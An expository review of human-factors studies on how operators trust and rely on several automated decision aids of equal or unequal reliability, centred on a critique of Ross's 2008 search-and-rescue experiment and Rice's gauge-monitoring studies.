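# Combining automated aids of similar or differing reliability: guidelines for operator decision-making

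## Automated aids, reliability and reliance

An automated aid detects, diagnoses or recommends something and leaves the decision to a person, the operator. Pilots, plant controllers, soldiers who run unmanned vehicles and ordinary drivers all use aids, and many use several at once. A current car may have collision warning, adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, each running independently. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, long concentrated on single aids. Using several raises the question of whether one aid's errors change how the operator treats the others.

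An operator might watch two displays, each with its own aid. If the left aid is correct 95% of the time and the right aid 75% of the time, the operator will see about five errors from the right aid for every one from the left over a long shift. The operator may start to treat the left aid as less reliable because of the right aid's errors, even though those errors don't affect it.

In the doctoral dissertation *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, which used a simulated search-and-rescue task, Ross (2008) advised designers to use several aids of similar high reliability where they can. If they must mix reliabilities, Ross advised them to expect and design for lower reliance on the better aid as well as the poorer one. Two aids form a uniform pair if they are equally reliable and a mixed pair if they are not. The advice is less simple than it sounds because "reliability"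 and "reliance" can each mean different things.

### What a reliability figure leaves out

Reliability is the share of an aid's outputs that are correct. For an alarm, silence also counts as an output, so the aid can err by sounding when there is no event (a false alarm) or by staying silent when there is one (a miss). A single reliability percentage combines both kinds of error.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave students one of two imperfect aids for monitoring a gauge. The needle left its safe range, which counted as a failure, on half of the 80 trials. One aid caught every failure but also gave false alarms on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The other never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The first two rows of the table give each aid's counts from the study. The last two rows give calculated counts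 for the same aids if only 40 of 800 trials had failures.

| Aid | Trials | Failures caught | Misses | False alarms | Correct silences | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to false alarms | 80 | 40 | 0 | 32 | 8 | 60% |
| Prone to misses | 80 | 8 | 32 | 0 | 40 | 60% |
| Prone to false alarms, rare failures | 800 | 40 | 0 | 608 | 152 | 24% |
| Prone to misses, rare failures | 800 | 8 | 32 | 0 | 760 | 96% |

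The two aids have the same reliability on the original trials but little else in common. On the 800 trials where failures are rare, the aid that catches every failure is 24% reliable, and the aid that catches one in five is 96% reliable. An aid that never sounded an alarm would be 95% reliable on those trials.

Let *p* be the share of trials with an event, *H* the chance of an alarm when there is an event, and *F* the chance of an alarm when there is none. Reliability is then *pH* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*), so it changes with *p* even when *H* and *F*, the properties of the aid itself, stay the same. The operator usually needs to know how likely a particular alarm or silence is to be correct. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, use the standard names for these probabilities. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that occur when there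 is an event, *pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*). The negative predictive value is the share of silences that occur when there is no event. For the aid prone to false alarms, the positive predictive value falls from 56% in the first row of the table to 6% in the third.

Designers can partly control which kind of error an alarm makes by setting its threshold, the amount of evidence that sets it off. A lower threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, by Wickens and Colcombe, reports two experiments on a cockpit alert for aircraft on conflicting courses. The first used an alert with 10 misses and 10 false alarms in 80 encounters, and the second used one with 4 misses and 16 false alarms, so both alerts were right 75% of the time. Designers mostly choose a low threshold because missing a collision is worse than raising a needless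 alarm, and since dangerous events are rare, this produces many false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe note that in some air traffic control systems, well over half of the conflict alarms may be false.

The type of error matters for advice about aids of "similar" reliability. If two aids are both 95% reliable, an operator may still find that one tends to raise false alarms while the other tends to miss emergencies.

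### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is the operator's attitude towards an aid, and reliance is acting on the aid's output. In their influential review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See propose that beliefs about the aid shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and this intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent reliance, as when an operator trusts an aid but has no time to switch it on, or finds that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. An operator who cannot do the task alone may also rely on an aid without trusting it much.

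Experimenters usually measure trust with a rating. Ross used a nine-point scale at the end of the session. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, had people rate their trust in each part of a simulated smart home from 0 to 100. Experimenters measure reliance from behaviour, commonly as the percentage of trials on which the operator's answer matches the aid's, as Ross did.

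Operators can agree more often with a good aid than with a poor one even when they ignore both. An operator who gets 80% of two-way choices right unaided, with errors unrelated to those of the aids, will agree with the 95% aid on 77% of trials and with the 75% aid on 65%. A gap in agreement is therefore weak evidence that operators have noticed the difference in reliability. It is safer to compare agreement with the same aid under two conditions, or to first record how people respond with no aid, as Wiczorek and colleagues did.

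Parasuraman and Riley gave the field the terms "misuse", for relying too much on automation, and "disuse", for relying on it too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied too much on their automated navigation system. When it malfunctioned, the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse occurred in paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which multiply when designers set a threshold without considering how rarely the event occurs.

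People in laboratory studies have relied on aids both too much and too little. Wickens and Colcombe cite evidence that people may keep depending on an aid after its reliability has fallen below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it. Wiczorek and colleagues found that students relied too little on better aids. They measured performance with *d′*, which is zero for guessing and rises as a person tells events from non-events more accurately. Students with no aid scored about 1. With one of the study's stronger aids they scored 2.05 and later 2.39, but they would have scored about 3.03 by always following the aid.

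Calibration is the match between an operator's trust or reliance and the aid's actual reliability. Lee and See add two finer terms, resolution and functional specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. An operator who rates their trust in the 95% reliable aid at 80 out of 100 and in the 75% reliable aid at 78 has poor resolution. Functional specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular component rather than the whole system. An operator with low functional specificity gives the left-hand and right-hand aids one shared rating, which can't be well calibrated for both if their reliabilities differ.

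### Alarms and silences

An operator can believe an aid's alarms without believing its silence, or the reverse. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, suggested this after an experiment in which students sorted items in a simulated production task with the help of a warning light of varying quality. Meyer's later analysis, *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, set out the distinction in full. Compliance is responding as the aid advises when it raises an alarm. Reliance on silence is taking no action while the aid is silent. Meyer calls this second response "reliance", which is easily confused with the broader sense of the word.

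In Meyer's analysis, a sensible operator treats compliance with alarms and reliance on silence separately. False alarms make alarms less believable, so they should lower compliance without changing reliance. Misses make silence less believable, so they should lower reliance without changing compliance. An operator who no longer trusts alarms answers them late or not at all. Ross retells the story of a prisoner who deliberately set off a motion detector during an escape. The guards had heard so many false alarms that they came slowly, and the prisoner got away. Distrust of silence instead leads the operator to keep checking the raw data, which harms performance on other tasks.

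People do not behave this neatly. The students in the study by Dixon and colleagues had to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while they watched the gauge. Those whose aid was prone to false alarms tracked worse than those with a perfect aid even before any alarm had sounded, which suggests that they were checking the gauge during silences. They did not need to, because that aid never missed a failure. However, it sounded on 72 of 80 trials, and someone who expects an alarm at any moment might reasonably look early. Misses, unlike false alarms, seemed to damage only reliance on silence.

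In a cleaner test by Wiczorek and colleagues, sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers after seeing a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat", and they learned after every trial whether they had been right. Making the green cues less accurate did not change responses to red cues. When only 75% of red cues were correct, the students made no measurable use of the green ones, although nine in ten of those were correct. With about 15 people in each group, the lack of an effect on red cues is the less certain finding. The effect on green cues agrees with Dixon and colleagues that false alarms also reduce reliance on an aid when it signals no threat, which logically they should not. This raises the question of whether false alarms from one aid can also reduce an operator's trust in a different aid on the next display.

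### System-wide and component-specific trust

Spillover is a change in trust in, or reliance on, one aid caused by the performance of another. Some papers call it contagion, bias or a "pull-down" effect. In the 1990s, researchers used simulated process plants to test whether distrust of one automated subsystem spreads to others. In *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), Keller and Rice used a gauge-monitoring task to test two strategies that an operator might follow. An operator with component-specific trust judges each aid on its own record, while one with system-wide trust treats the aids as one unit with a single level of trust.

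In an invented example, operators give a 95% reliable aid a trust rating of 90 when its partner is equally reliable, and a 75% reliable aid a rating of 60 when its partner is equally unreliable. If one aid of each kind is then paired, component-specific trust predicts that the ratings will stay at 90 and 60. System-wide trust in its pure form predicts a single rating for both, perhaps 75, so trust in the good aid falls and trust in the poor aid rises. The same should hold for reliance. Ross predicted movement in both directions, but most later definitions, including the one in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016), mention only that an unreliable aid lowers trust in the other aids. For safety, the rise may matter as much, because an operator who trusts the poor aid too much will follow it when it is wrong.

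Ratings of 84 and 65 would fall between the two predictions. The operator can clearly tell which aid is better, but each rating has moved towards the other. Lopez and colleagues count this as system-wide trust because they include any contamination between components. The term can therefore mean anything from a total failure to tell two aids apart to a small shift in ratings, so the size of the effect deserves more attention than the label. The test for spillover is whether operators rate the good aid lower than they would beside an equally good one, or lower than they did before the other aid began to fail. Comparing the two aids within a mixed pair cannot settle whether spillover occurred.

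Spillover can be reasonable. If two aids share a sensor or run the same software, errors in one are fair evidence about the other's reliability. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant that is safe only while every subsystem works. The designer may want the operator to stop using all the subsystems once one becomes unreliable.

### Separate tasks and the same judgement

Advice about combining two aids depends on how they relate to the operator's work. In the first arrangement, each aid serves its own task, as with the operator who has two displays. Similarly, in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011), participants watched four gauges for failures with the help of aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. An alarm on one gauge carries no information about another. If the aids have no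 common parts, any spillover of trust between them is a calibration error.

In the second arrangement, both aids inform the same judgement. For example, two detectors process the same camera image, and one marks a vehicle where the other marks nothing. Here the weaker aid's output is evidence about whether the stronger one is right, so it is reasonable for the operator to lose some confidence in the stronger aid when the two conflict. Part of the drop in measured reliance is also unavoidable, because on a yes-or-no question the operator cannot agree with both aids when they conflict. If their errors are independent, two 95% aids will conflict on 9.5% of cases, while a 95% aid and a 75% aid will conflict on 27.5%. Agreement with the better aid can therefore fall in the mixed pair even if trust does not change, because the operator faces more conflicts and sometimes sides with the weaker aid.

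If two aids advise on the same judgement, the designer can remove the weaker one and the operator will still have advice on every case. But when the aids serve separate tasks, removing the 75% aid leaves the right-hand display with no aid, and whether that is an improvement depends on how well the operator can watch it alone.

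## The 2008 search-and-rescue experiment behind the guidelines

Ross studied aids that served separate tasks. Participants watched video from two robots searching different rooms of an office building, and each robot had its own aid. The dissertation ends with five guidelines for systems in which one operator works with two aids, which Ross calls "agents":

1. "If possible use multiple agents" of similar high reliability.
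2. If the agents must differ in reliability, "expect and design for a drop in reliance" on both the better and the poorer ones.
3. Stress the intelligence of robotic aids, so that operators don't expect them to be either perfect or useless.
4. Allow for a drop in reliance after obvious errors, especially errors by human teammates.
5. Watch how operators use a system as well as asking whether they trust it, because the two can diverge.

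The advice about mixing reliabilities comes from the last of the dissertation's four experiments. The other three prepared for it, and some choices made in them limit what designers can conclude.

### Choosing a good aid and a poor one

Participants imagined that terrorists had released a dangerous chemical in the building. A robot drove itself from room to room and sent back a short clip of each, which showed a terrorist, an unconscious civilian, a bomb or an empty room. The participant clicked one of four buttons to report what the clip showed. Ross first had 25 students try different speeds, and settled on five seconds of video followed by five seconds to answer. Another 65 students then judged 300 clips without any aid, to establish how hard each clip was. They did better than Ross expected. Nearly everyone spotted the terrorists, even through added static, but some of the bombs were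 spotted by fewer than a third of the students.

The third experiment added an aid that suggested an answer for each clip. Ross divided 140 people into seven groups of 20. One group had no aid, and the others had aids that were right 75%, 80%, 85%, 90%, 95% or 99% of the time. Everyone judged 120 clips, 36 of which contained a target. Each aid made equal numbers of misses and false alarms, so the 75% aid missed 15 of the 36 targets and raised 15 false alarms in the 84 empty rooms. Only 58% of its alarms were correct, and it was only slightly more accurate overall than answering "empty" every time, which would have been right on 70% of the clips.

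People with no aid were right about 82% of the time. Ross wanted one aid less accurate than this and one more accurate, and wanted people to trust and rely on the better one significantly more. Ross chose 75% for the poor aid, describing it as the only level below unaided accuracy, although 80% was slightly below it too. Among the better aids, people trusted only those at 95% and 99% significantly more than the 75% aid. Ross chose the 95% aid because it would make three errors in a session of 60 clips, enough for one each on an easy, a moderate and a hard clip, whereas the 99% aid would make only one.

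Ross chose a wide gap to improve the chance of detecting spillover, so designers can't use the results to determine how similar two aids need to be. A 95% aid beside a 90% aid might produce less spillover or none, but Ross did not test such a pair.

### Two feeds and two aids

For the main experiment, Ross recruited 330 people at the University of Central Florida, whose average age was 21, and lost one person's data to a technical failure. Each of the remaining 329 watched two feeds side by side for ten minutes, with 60 clips on each. One group had no aids. Everyone else had two aids that were 95% reliable, two that were 75% reliable, or one of each. Two 95% aids would make about six errors in the session, a mixed pair 18, and two 75% aids 30.

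Ross also varied what people believed the aids to be. Some thought the recommendations came from two students who had already done the task, and saw a composite female face and a composite male face. Others thought they came from "contrast detectors", which searched the video by algorithm. Some of these participants saw two identical robots, and the rest saw two robots of different colour and shape, supposedly with different algorithms. Ross had scripted every recommendation in advance. Crossing the three kinds of pair with the three descriptions gave nine groups of about 33 people.

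Ross expected the most spillover between identical robots, because people would see them as the least independent, and the least between the two students.

Participants did not know how reliable the aids were. During practice they saw only correct recommendations, although the experimenter warned them that these were just a demonstration. They could accept or ignore any recommendation, and unanswered clips counted as errors. Ross measured reliance as agreement with the aid, and trust with a single question about how much the participant had trusted that teammate's decisions overall.

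### Changes in reliance and trust

The table compares each aid's results when it was paired with an equally reliable aid with its results when the other aid's reliability differed. The percentages are averages across the three descriptions of the aids, calculated from the group means in the dissertation.

| Measure | Aid | Uniform pair | Mixed pair | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the aid | 95% | 84.7% | 83.0% | −1.7 |
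| Agreement with the aid | 75% | 76.5% | 76.5% | 0.0 |
| Participants' own accuracy on that feed | 95% | 83.5% | 82.4% | −1.2 |
| Participants' own accuracy on that feed | 75% | 76.8% | 76.4% | −0.4 |
| Trust, from 1 to 9 | 95% | 7.07 | 6.84 | −0.23 |
| Trust, from 1 to 9 | 75% | 5.59 | 6.03 | +0.44 |

Agreement with the 95% aid fell from about 85% to 83% when it was paired with a 75% aid, a drop of about one recommendation over 60 clips. Ross reports the effect as *g* = 0.28, meaning that the groups differed by 28% of a standard deviation. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from Ross's figures, runs from almost zero to about 3.5 percentage points, so the real drop could be negligible or as large as two recommendations in 60. Agreement with the 75% aid did not change (*g* = 0.01), with a confidence interval of about one recommendation in either direction.

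The two aids never assessed the same room, so conflict between them can't explain the drop. But the drop does not prove that people distrusted the good aid. Someone who keeps double-checking the poor aid's feed has less attention for the good aid's feed, so they may make more mistakes there and disagree with the good aid more often.

The loss of accuracy was also small. People with two good aids were right on 83.5% of clips, while people with a mixed pair were right on 82.4% of the clips on the good aid's feed, a drop of about one percentage point, if the difference is real. General reluctance to follow a good aid lowered accuracy more. People with two good aids would have been right on 95% of clips if they had accepted every recommendation, which is more than eleven points higher than they scored. Some of that reluctance was reasonable, since nobody had told them how good the aid was.

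People trusted the poor aid more when it was paired with a good aid than with another poor one (*g* = 0.24). They trusted the good aid slightly less when it was paired with a poor one, but this change was not statistically significant. The gap between the two aids' trust ratings shrank from 1.48 points to 0.81, which is consistent with system-wide trust, but most of the shrinkage came from extra trust in the poor aid. People still followed the poor aid no more often when its partner was good, which is safer than if their reliance on it had risen and their trust had not.

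Ross bases the guideline about watching what operators do on this mismatch and offers two explanations for it. People may be more careful with their actions than with their ratings. Participants also rated their overall trust only once, at the end, but decided whether to agree on each clip. Across all participants with aids, those who reported more trust did agree more often, but the correlation was modest (*r* = 0.37).

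### The evidence for a drop on both aids

The pooled results show no drop in reliance on the 75% aid in a mixed pair, although a designer who had read only the guidelines would expect reliance on that aid to fall too. Ross argues that it does fall, based on the separate results for human teammates, different robots and identical robots, which the next table gives as effect sizes. A negative number means that people relied on or trusted the aid less in a mixed pair than in a uniform one.

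| Description of the aids | Reliance, 75% aid | Reliance, 95% aid | Trust, 75% aid | Trust, 95% aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human teammates | −0.07 | −0.32 | +0.59 | +0.35 |
| Different robots | +0.26 | −0.21 | +0.23 | −0.53 |
| Identical robots | −0.20 | −0.31 | −0.01 | −0.37 |

Five of the six reliance figures are negative. Ross suggests that when teammates are unequal, people feel freer to disagree with either of them. The 95% aid fits this explanation, with three drops of similar size. The 75% aid doesn't fit it, because its two drops and one rise average almost exactly zero and none of the three is statistically significant. The two drops are also tiny in practice, at a quarter of one recommendation in 60 for human teammates and about three-quarters of one for identical robots. The rise for different robots is larger than either drop.

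Elsewhere in the dissertation, Ross describes the results more accurately, writing that people seemed able to "keep their reliance upon these agents to relatively nonbiased levels". On this evidence, designers should expect a slight drop in reliance on the better aid and no clear change for the poorer one. The wider advice may still be prudent as a precaution, because the experiment can't rule out a drop of one recommendation in 60 for the poorer aid, although Ross did not find one.

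The comparison between human and robot teammates is weaker still. For each description, Ross averaged the sizes of the two reliance effects, ignoring their direction. The averages were 0.20 for human teammates, 0.24 for different robots and 0.26 for identical robots. Ross predicted this order, but with only 33 people in a group, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.2 even if mixing the aids made no difference. Ross accepts that the figures are too close together to give more than limited support.

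For trust, the order was the opposite of the prediction. Ratings of human teammates changed the most, and both teammates seemed to gain from being paired with an unequal partner. The poor teammate's rating rose from 5.40 to 6.30 and the good one's from 6.65 to 7.21. Ross discusses the good teammate's rise as significant, but it was not (*p* = 0.16). Ratings of identical robots changed the least. With different robots, the two ratings in the mixed pair were so close, at 6.15 and 6.64, that they did not differ significantly. Ross warns that operators in such a system might fail to notice which machine is inaccurate. Participants still agreed with the better robot significantly more often, although that is weak evidence that they had noticed the difference.

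The advice to use aids of "similar high reliability" also combines two claims. The experiment gives good support for high reliability but much weaker support for similarity. People with two 95% aids were right on 83.5% of clips, against 76.8% for people with two 75% aids and 76.6% for people with none. Testing similarity alone would require comparing pairs with the same average reliability, such as two 85% aids against one 95% aid and one 75% aid. Ross did not do this, but the uniform pairs allow a rough check. If each aid in the mixed pair had helped as much as it did beside an equally reliable one, participants would have averaged 80.2% across the two feeds. They averaged 79.4%, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

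### Agreement by coincidence

People who ignore both aids still agree more often with the better one, so some of the agreement that Ross measured is coincidence. To work out how much, let *a* be the share of clips that a person gets right without help and *r* the reliability of the aid, and suppose that the two make their errors independently. They agree when both are right, and also when both give the same wrong answer. Expected agreement is then

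*ar* + *q*(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)

where *q* is the chance that two wrong answers match. If there are only two possible answers, *q* is 1. The search-and-rescue task had four, so *q* could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the table gives a range for each aid.

| Agreement | 95% aid | 75% aid |
|---|---|---|
| By coincidence, if people are right 82% of the time unaided | 78–79% | 62–66% |
| By coincidence, if people are right 76.6% of the time unaided | 73–74% | 57–63% |
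| Observed in uniform pairs | 84.7% | 76.5% |
| Observed in mixed pairs | 83.0% | 76.5% |

The 82% comes from people who watched a single feed in the third experiment. The better baseline is the 76.6% accuracy of the group with no aids in the main experiment, because two feeds are harder to watch than one.

On that baseline, people who ignored the aids would agree with the 95% aid 11 to 15 percentage points more often than with the 75% aid. The observed gap in uniform pairs was only about 8 points, so the agreement figures do not establish Ross's conclusion that participants adjusted their reliance to suit each aid's reliability. The trust ratings are better evidence that participants could tell a good aid from a poor one.

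The same problem affects the third experiment, in which the aid's reliability explained 46% of the variation in agreement but only 11% of the variation in trust. *The Effect Of Automation Reliability On User Automation Trust And Reliance* (Ross, Szalma and colleagues, 2008) also reports that reliability affected reliance much more than trust in a search-and-rescue task. Part of such a difference comes from operators agreeing with the aid by coincidence, which has no equivalent in trust ratings.

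Participants seem to have used both aids, since they agreed with each more often than they would have by coincidence. They agreed with the 75% aid at least 13 points more often than expected, but were no more accurate than people with no aid. They probably accepted some correct recommendations on clips they would otherwise have got wrong, and lost as much accuracy by accepting incorrect ones.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a way to correct for coincidental agreement in studies where people never record an answer before they see the advice. For each case, researchers take the share of an unaided group that disagreed with the recommendation and calculate what fraction of that disagreement disappeared in the advised group. A rough application to Ross's averages, with the 76.6% baseline, gives an acceptance rate for the 95% aid of 41–44% in a uniform pair and 35–37% in a mixed pair. For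 the 75% aid, the rate is 36–45% in both types of pair. So where people would otherwise have disagreed, they may have accepted the 95% aid's advice hardly more often than the 75% aid's.

These rates depend on errors being independent, which is doubtful here because Ross deliberately placed some of the aids' errors on hard clips. If an aid misses a well-hidden bomb and the participant overlooks it too, both will answer "empty". Shared errors like this raise coincidental agreement, especially for the 75% aid, which makes more errors. So the true acceptance rate for the poor aid is probably lower than the estimate. With the original records, Ross's group with no aids would allow a proper clip-by-clip calculation.

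Coincidental agreement does not undermine the main finding on spillover, because it should be about the same in both settings where the 95% aid was compared. The drop of 1.7 points is small compared with 85%, but it is about 15% of the agreement that coincidence can't explain.

A direct measure would have avoided most of these difficulties. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes the agreement fraction, which is how often people agree with advice, from the switch fraction, which is how often they change a first answer after seeing the advice. Ross's participants saw the recommendation before giving their only answer, so the experiment could not measure a switch fraction.

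### Reliance after an error

Ross also recorded whether, after an aid made a mistake, people agreed with its next recommendation, which was always correct. A programming fault kept the 95% aids from making errors on the hardest clips, so the comparison of obvious and subtle errors uses only the 75% aids. The more obvious the error, the less often people agreed with the next recommendation, and the effect was large.

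After errors on easy and moderate clips, people were less willing to agree with a human teammate than with a robot. Ross had predicted the reverse, because earlier research suggested that people expect machines to be perfect and reject them when they fail. One explanation in the dissertation is that people blame a human's obvious mistake on carelessness and a machine's on a glitch. Another is that they forgive an "intelligent" machine more readily than they would a calculator. The advice to stress the intelligence of robotic aids came from this second explanation. But Ross did not vary how intelligent the robots seemed and left the idea for future research, so designers should treat the advice as an untested hypothesis.

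The type of error also mattered. People agreed with the next recommendation 80% of the time after a false alarm and 95% after a miss. This fits the evidence from Dixon and colleagues that false alarms do wider damage than misses. But a simpler explanation is that participants did not notice many of the misses. Someone who has also overlooked the bomb has no reason to doubt the aid. Ross did not record which errors people noticed, and recommends that later studies do so. The comparison also assumes that the next clip was equally hard after both types of error.

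These results all concern later agreement with the aid that made the mistake. A more direct test of spillover would be to check whether an obvious error on the left-hand feed made people less likely to accept the next recommendation on the right-hand feed. Ross's analysis did not include that comparison, although the trial-by-trial records would suit it well.

### Limits of the experiment

The participants were mostly young people at a university, doing an unfamiliar task for ten minutes with no real consequences. In that time, a 95% reliable aid made about three errors on its feed, which gave participants little evidence of how reliable it was. Trained operators who use the same equipment for months would have far more evidence about each aid. They might learn to judge each one separately, or they might get into the habit of treating them alike. Ross also suspected that people would be less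 careful with aids that act on their own than with aids that only make recommendations, and that mixing reliabilities might then have a greater effect on reliance.

Ross measured trust with only one question per aid, asked once at the end, to avoid interrupting participants and to get an overall judgement. Ross acknowledged that more frequent ratings might have detected smaller effects. Some participants also found the two composite faces uncannily alike, which may have made them doubt that their human teammates were real.

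Several of the tests were one-tailed, meaning that Ross looked for a change only in the predicted direction, which makes it easier to reach significance. The rise in trust in the poor aid had a one-tailed *p*-value of 0.04. A two-tailed test would give about 0.09, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The drop in reliance on the good aid would still pass, but only just, at about 0.048. Ross also made many other comparisons, and a few are likely to reach significance by chance, so both results need support from other studies.

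The most serious gap for a designer is that no group had a good aid on one feed and no aid on the other, so the experiment can't show whether a poor second aid is worse than none. People with one good and one poor aid were right on 76.4% of the clips on the poor aid's feed, and people with no aids were right on 76.6%, so the poor aid seems to have added nothing on its own feed. But someone with only a good aid might have had more attention for the unaided feed and done better than 76.6% there. Or the extra work of watching one feed unaided might have reduced agreement with the good aid as much as a poor second aid did. In that case, removing the 75% aid would not have restored the lost reliance on the 95% one.

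## Gauge-monitoring experiments with one unreliable aid

Ross found that people relied only slightly less on a good aid when they used it alongside a poor one. Stephen Rice and several colleagues reached a more worrying conclusion in experiments published between 2009 and 2013, which tested whether one poor aid would lower reliance on the others. Participants watched gauges for failures, and each gauge had its own aid, so the aids served separate tasks, as in Ross's experiment. The first experiments used two gauges, and later ones used four and then eight.

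### Two gauges and a simulated drone

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 participants do two tasks at once. For pursuit tracking, which stood in for flying a drone, they kept a cursor on a moving target. They also monitored two gauges whose aids differed in reliability. Tracking takes up much of a person's attention, which gives them a reason to use the aids.

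The journal article on this work is *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids*. According to Rice and colleagues, the aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, their errors were false alarms, and participants could agree with an aid or ignore it.

Keller and Rice concluded that participants pooled their experience of the two aids into a single estimate of the whole system's reliability, rather than judging each aid separately. Suppose an operator does this and overrules each aid as often as they believe it to be wrong. If one aid is 100% reliable and the other 75%, the average is 87.5%, so the operator will overrule each aid about 25 times for every 200 outputs it gives. All 25 of those decisions are mistakes when the aid is perfect. The other aid is wrong 50 times, so the operator overrules it too rarely.

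The tracking task makes the result harder to interpret. Someone who is busy flying may not register which gauge the last false alarm came from, and so may form a single estimate of reliability because they lack the information to form two. They may also respond late to the good aid because the poor aid's false alarms have used up their time. Neither explanation requires distrust of the good aid. Rice and colleagues later listed two other limitations: the sample was small and came from one university, and the poor aid made up half of the system because there were only two gauges.

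### Four gauges, with information and feedback

Rice and Geels (2010) changed several of these features at once. According to Rice and colleagues, Rice and Geels dropped the tracking task, used four gauges with three perfect aids and one imperfect aid, and had the imperfect aid miss failures instead of raising false alarms. Participants only had to watch the gauges, and the results were still similar. Geels and colleagues presented the same kind of test at a conference in 2011, with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. The two accounts are so similar that they may describe the same experiment.

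The researchers also tested a remedy by varying the information and feedback that participants received. The information told people how reliable each aid was, and Winter, Rice and Reid describe it as accurate and detailed in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*. Feedback lets people check their own answers, and therefore the aids, as they go.

Information and feedback improved participants' overall performance but had much less effect on how they distributed their agreement among the aids, which Geels and colleagues still describe as "largely" system-wide. Performance can improve when people follow good advice more often in general, while calibration depends on treating the aids differently. Suppose that participants agree with each of four aids on 80% of trials and, after learning the reliabilities, on 90%. Their accuracy will rise because three of the aids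 are perfect, but they are still treating the 70% aid like the others. In *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, a report on research for the US Air Force, Shaw (2022) similarly writes that accuracy in the gauge experiments improved when people knew that the aids were perfectly reliable, but that system-wide trust remained the dominant strategy.

The result with information is more telling, because some spillover is reasonable without it. A participant who has seen one aid fail does not know that the other three are perfect. An aid that is wrong 5% of the time still has about a one in five chance of producing 30 correct outputs in a row (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21), so a cautious operator who knows that one aid is faulty has reason to keep checking similar aids for quite a while. That reason disappears once the experimenter reveals that the other aids are never wrong, if the operator believes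 it. A participant who doubted the experimenter would behave just like one who judged all the aids as a single unit.

Shaw tested disclosure and feedback again with 161 students, who supervised four simulated drones. Software on each drone labelled vehicles in photographs as enemy or friendly, and participants could look at the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the label without looking. In some groups one drone was right only 70% of the time, while the other three were always right. The informed groups learned each drone's accuracy beforehand and received feedback after every response.

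Among participants with a faulty drone, those without this help trusted all four drones about equally and checked their photographs about equally often. Those with the help gave trust ratings that better matched the drones' actual accuracy, but performed only slightly better. *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016), which appears to report the same experiment, adds that informed participants still rated the perfect drones as less trustworthy when one of the four was inaccurate.

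Because Shaw's informed participants received both disclosure and feedback, the experiment can't show which of the two made their trust ratings differ between drones. Feedback may have mattered a great deal, because a participant who accepts a label without looking at the photograph can't discover that it was wrong unless told. The uninformed group may therefore have given the drones equal ratings partly because some participants did not know which one was faulty.

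Disclosure can also raise trust without making it more discriminating. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, which tested a single target-recognition aid, participants who learned its false-alarm rate trusted it more than those who did not, whether the rate was low or high. Equal trust was reasonable there because the researchers had kept overall reliability constant. But operators who are given a figure for each of several aids may similarly trust all of them a little more, which would help performance without correcting how their trust differs from one aid to another.

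### Eight gauges and two kinds of error

Rice's group next compared false alarms with misses. *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark, 2013) and *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) both describe a panel of eight gauges, and may again be two accounts of one experiment. The first aid was either perfect, for comparison, or 70% reliable, with errors that were either all false alarms or all misses. The other seven aids were always right. The sample was larger than in the earlier work, but the participants again came from a single university.

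The important measurements were compliance with the seven perfect aids and reliance on their silence. Tunstall and colleagues found that both false alarms and misses by the first aid spilled over to the perfect ones, and that false alarms spilled over more on both measures.

Research on single aids would suggest a different pattern. Rice and Hunt, in *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation*, summarise earlier work that broadly agrees with Meyer's prediction that false alarms lower compliance and misses lower reliance on the aid's silence. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, got the same result with 68 participants and one collision-avoidance aid for drones. Participants complied more when the aid was prone to misses, and relied more on its silence when it was prone to false alarms.

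False alarms did more damage than misses on both measures, so people probably lost confidence in the panel as a whole. If they had instead applied those separate lessons to the other gauges, a false alarm on the first gauge would have made them doubt the other aids' alarms, and a miss would have made them doubt the other aids' silences. Misses would then have reduced reliance on silence more than false alarms did. A general loss of confidence also agrees with the single-aid experiments by Dixon and colleagues and by Wiczorek and colleagues, in which false alarms made people rely less on an aid's silence as well as its alarms.

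One proposed reason for the greater effect of false alarms is that people notice them more. After a false alarm, the operator checks the gauge, finds nothing wrong and sees that the aid's error wasted their time. A miss makes no sound, so the operator discovers it only by looking at the right gauge at the right moment or by hearing about it later. If the operator keeps one running estimate of reliability for the whole panel, any error they notice on any gauge lowers it. They then act more slowly on a good aid's alarm and check its gauge sooner when it is silent.

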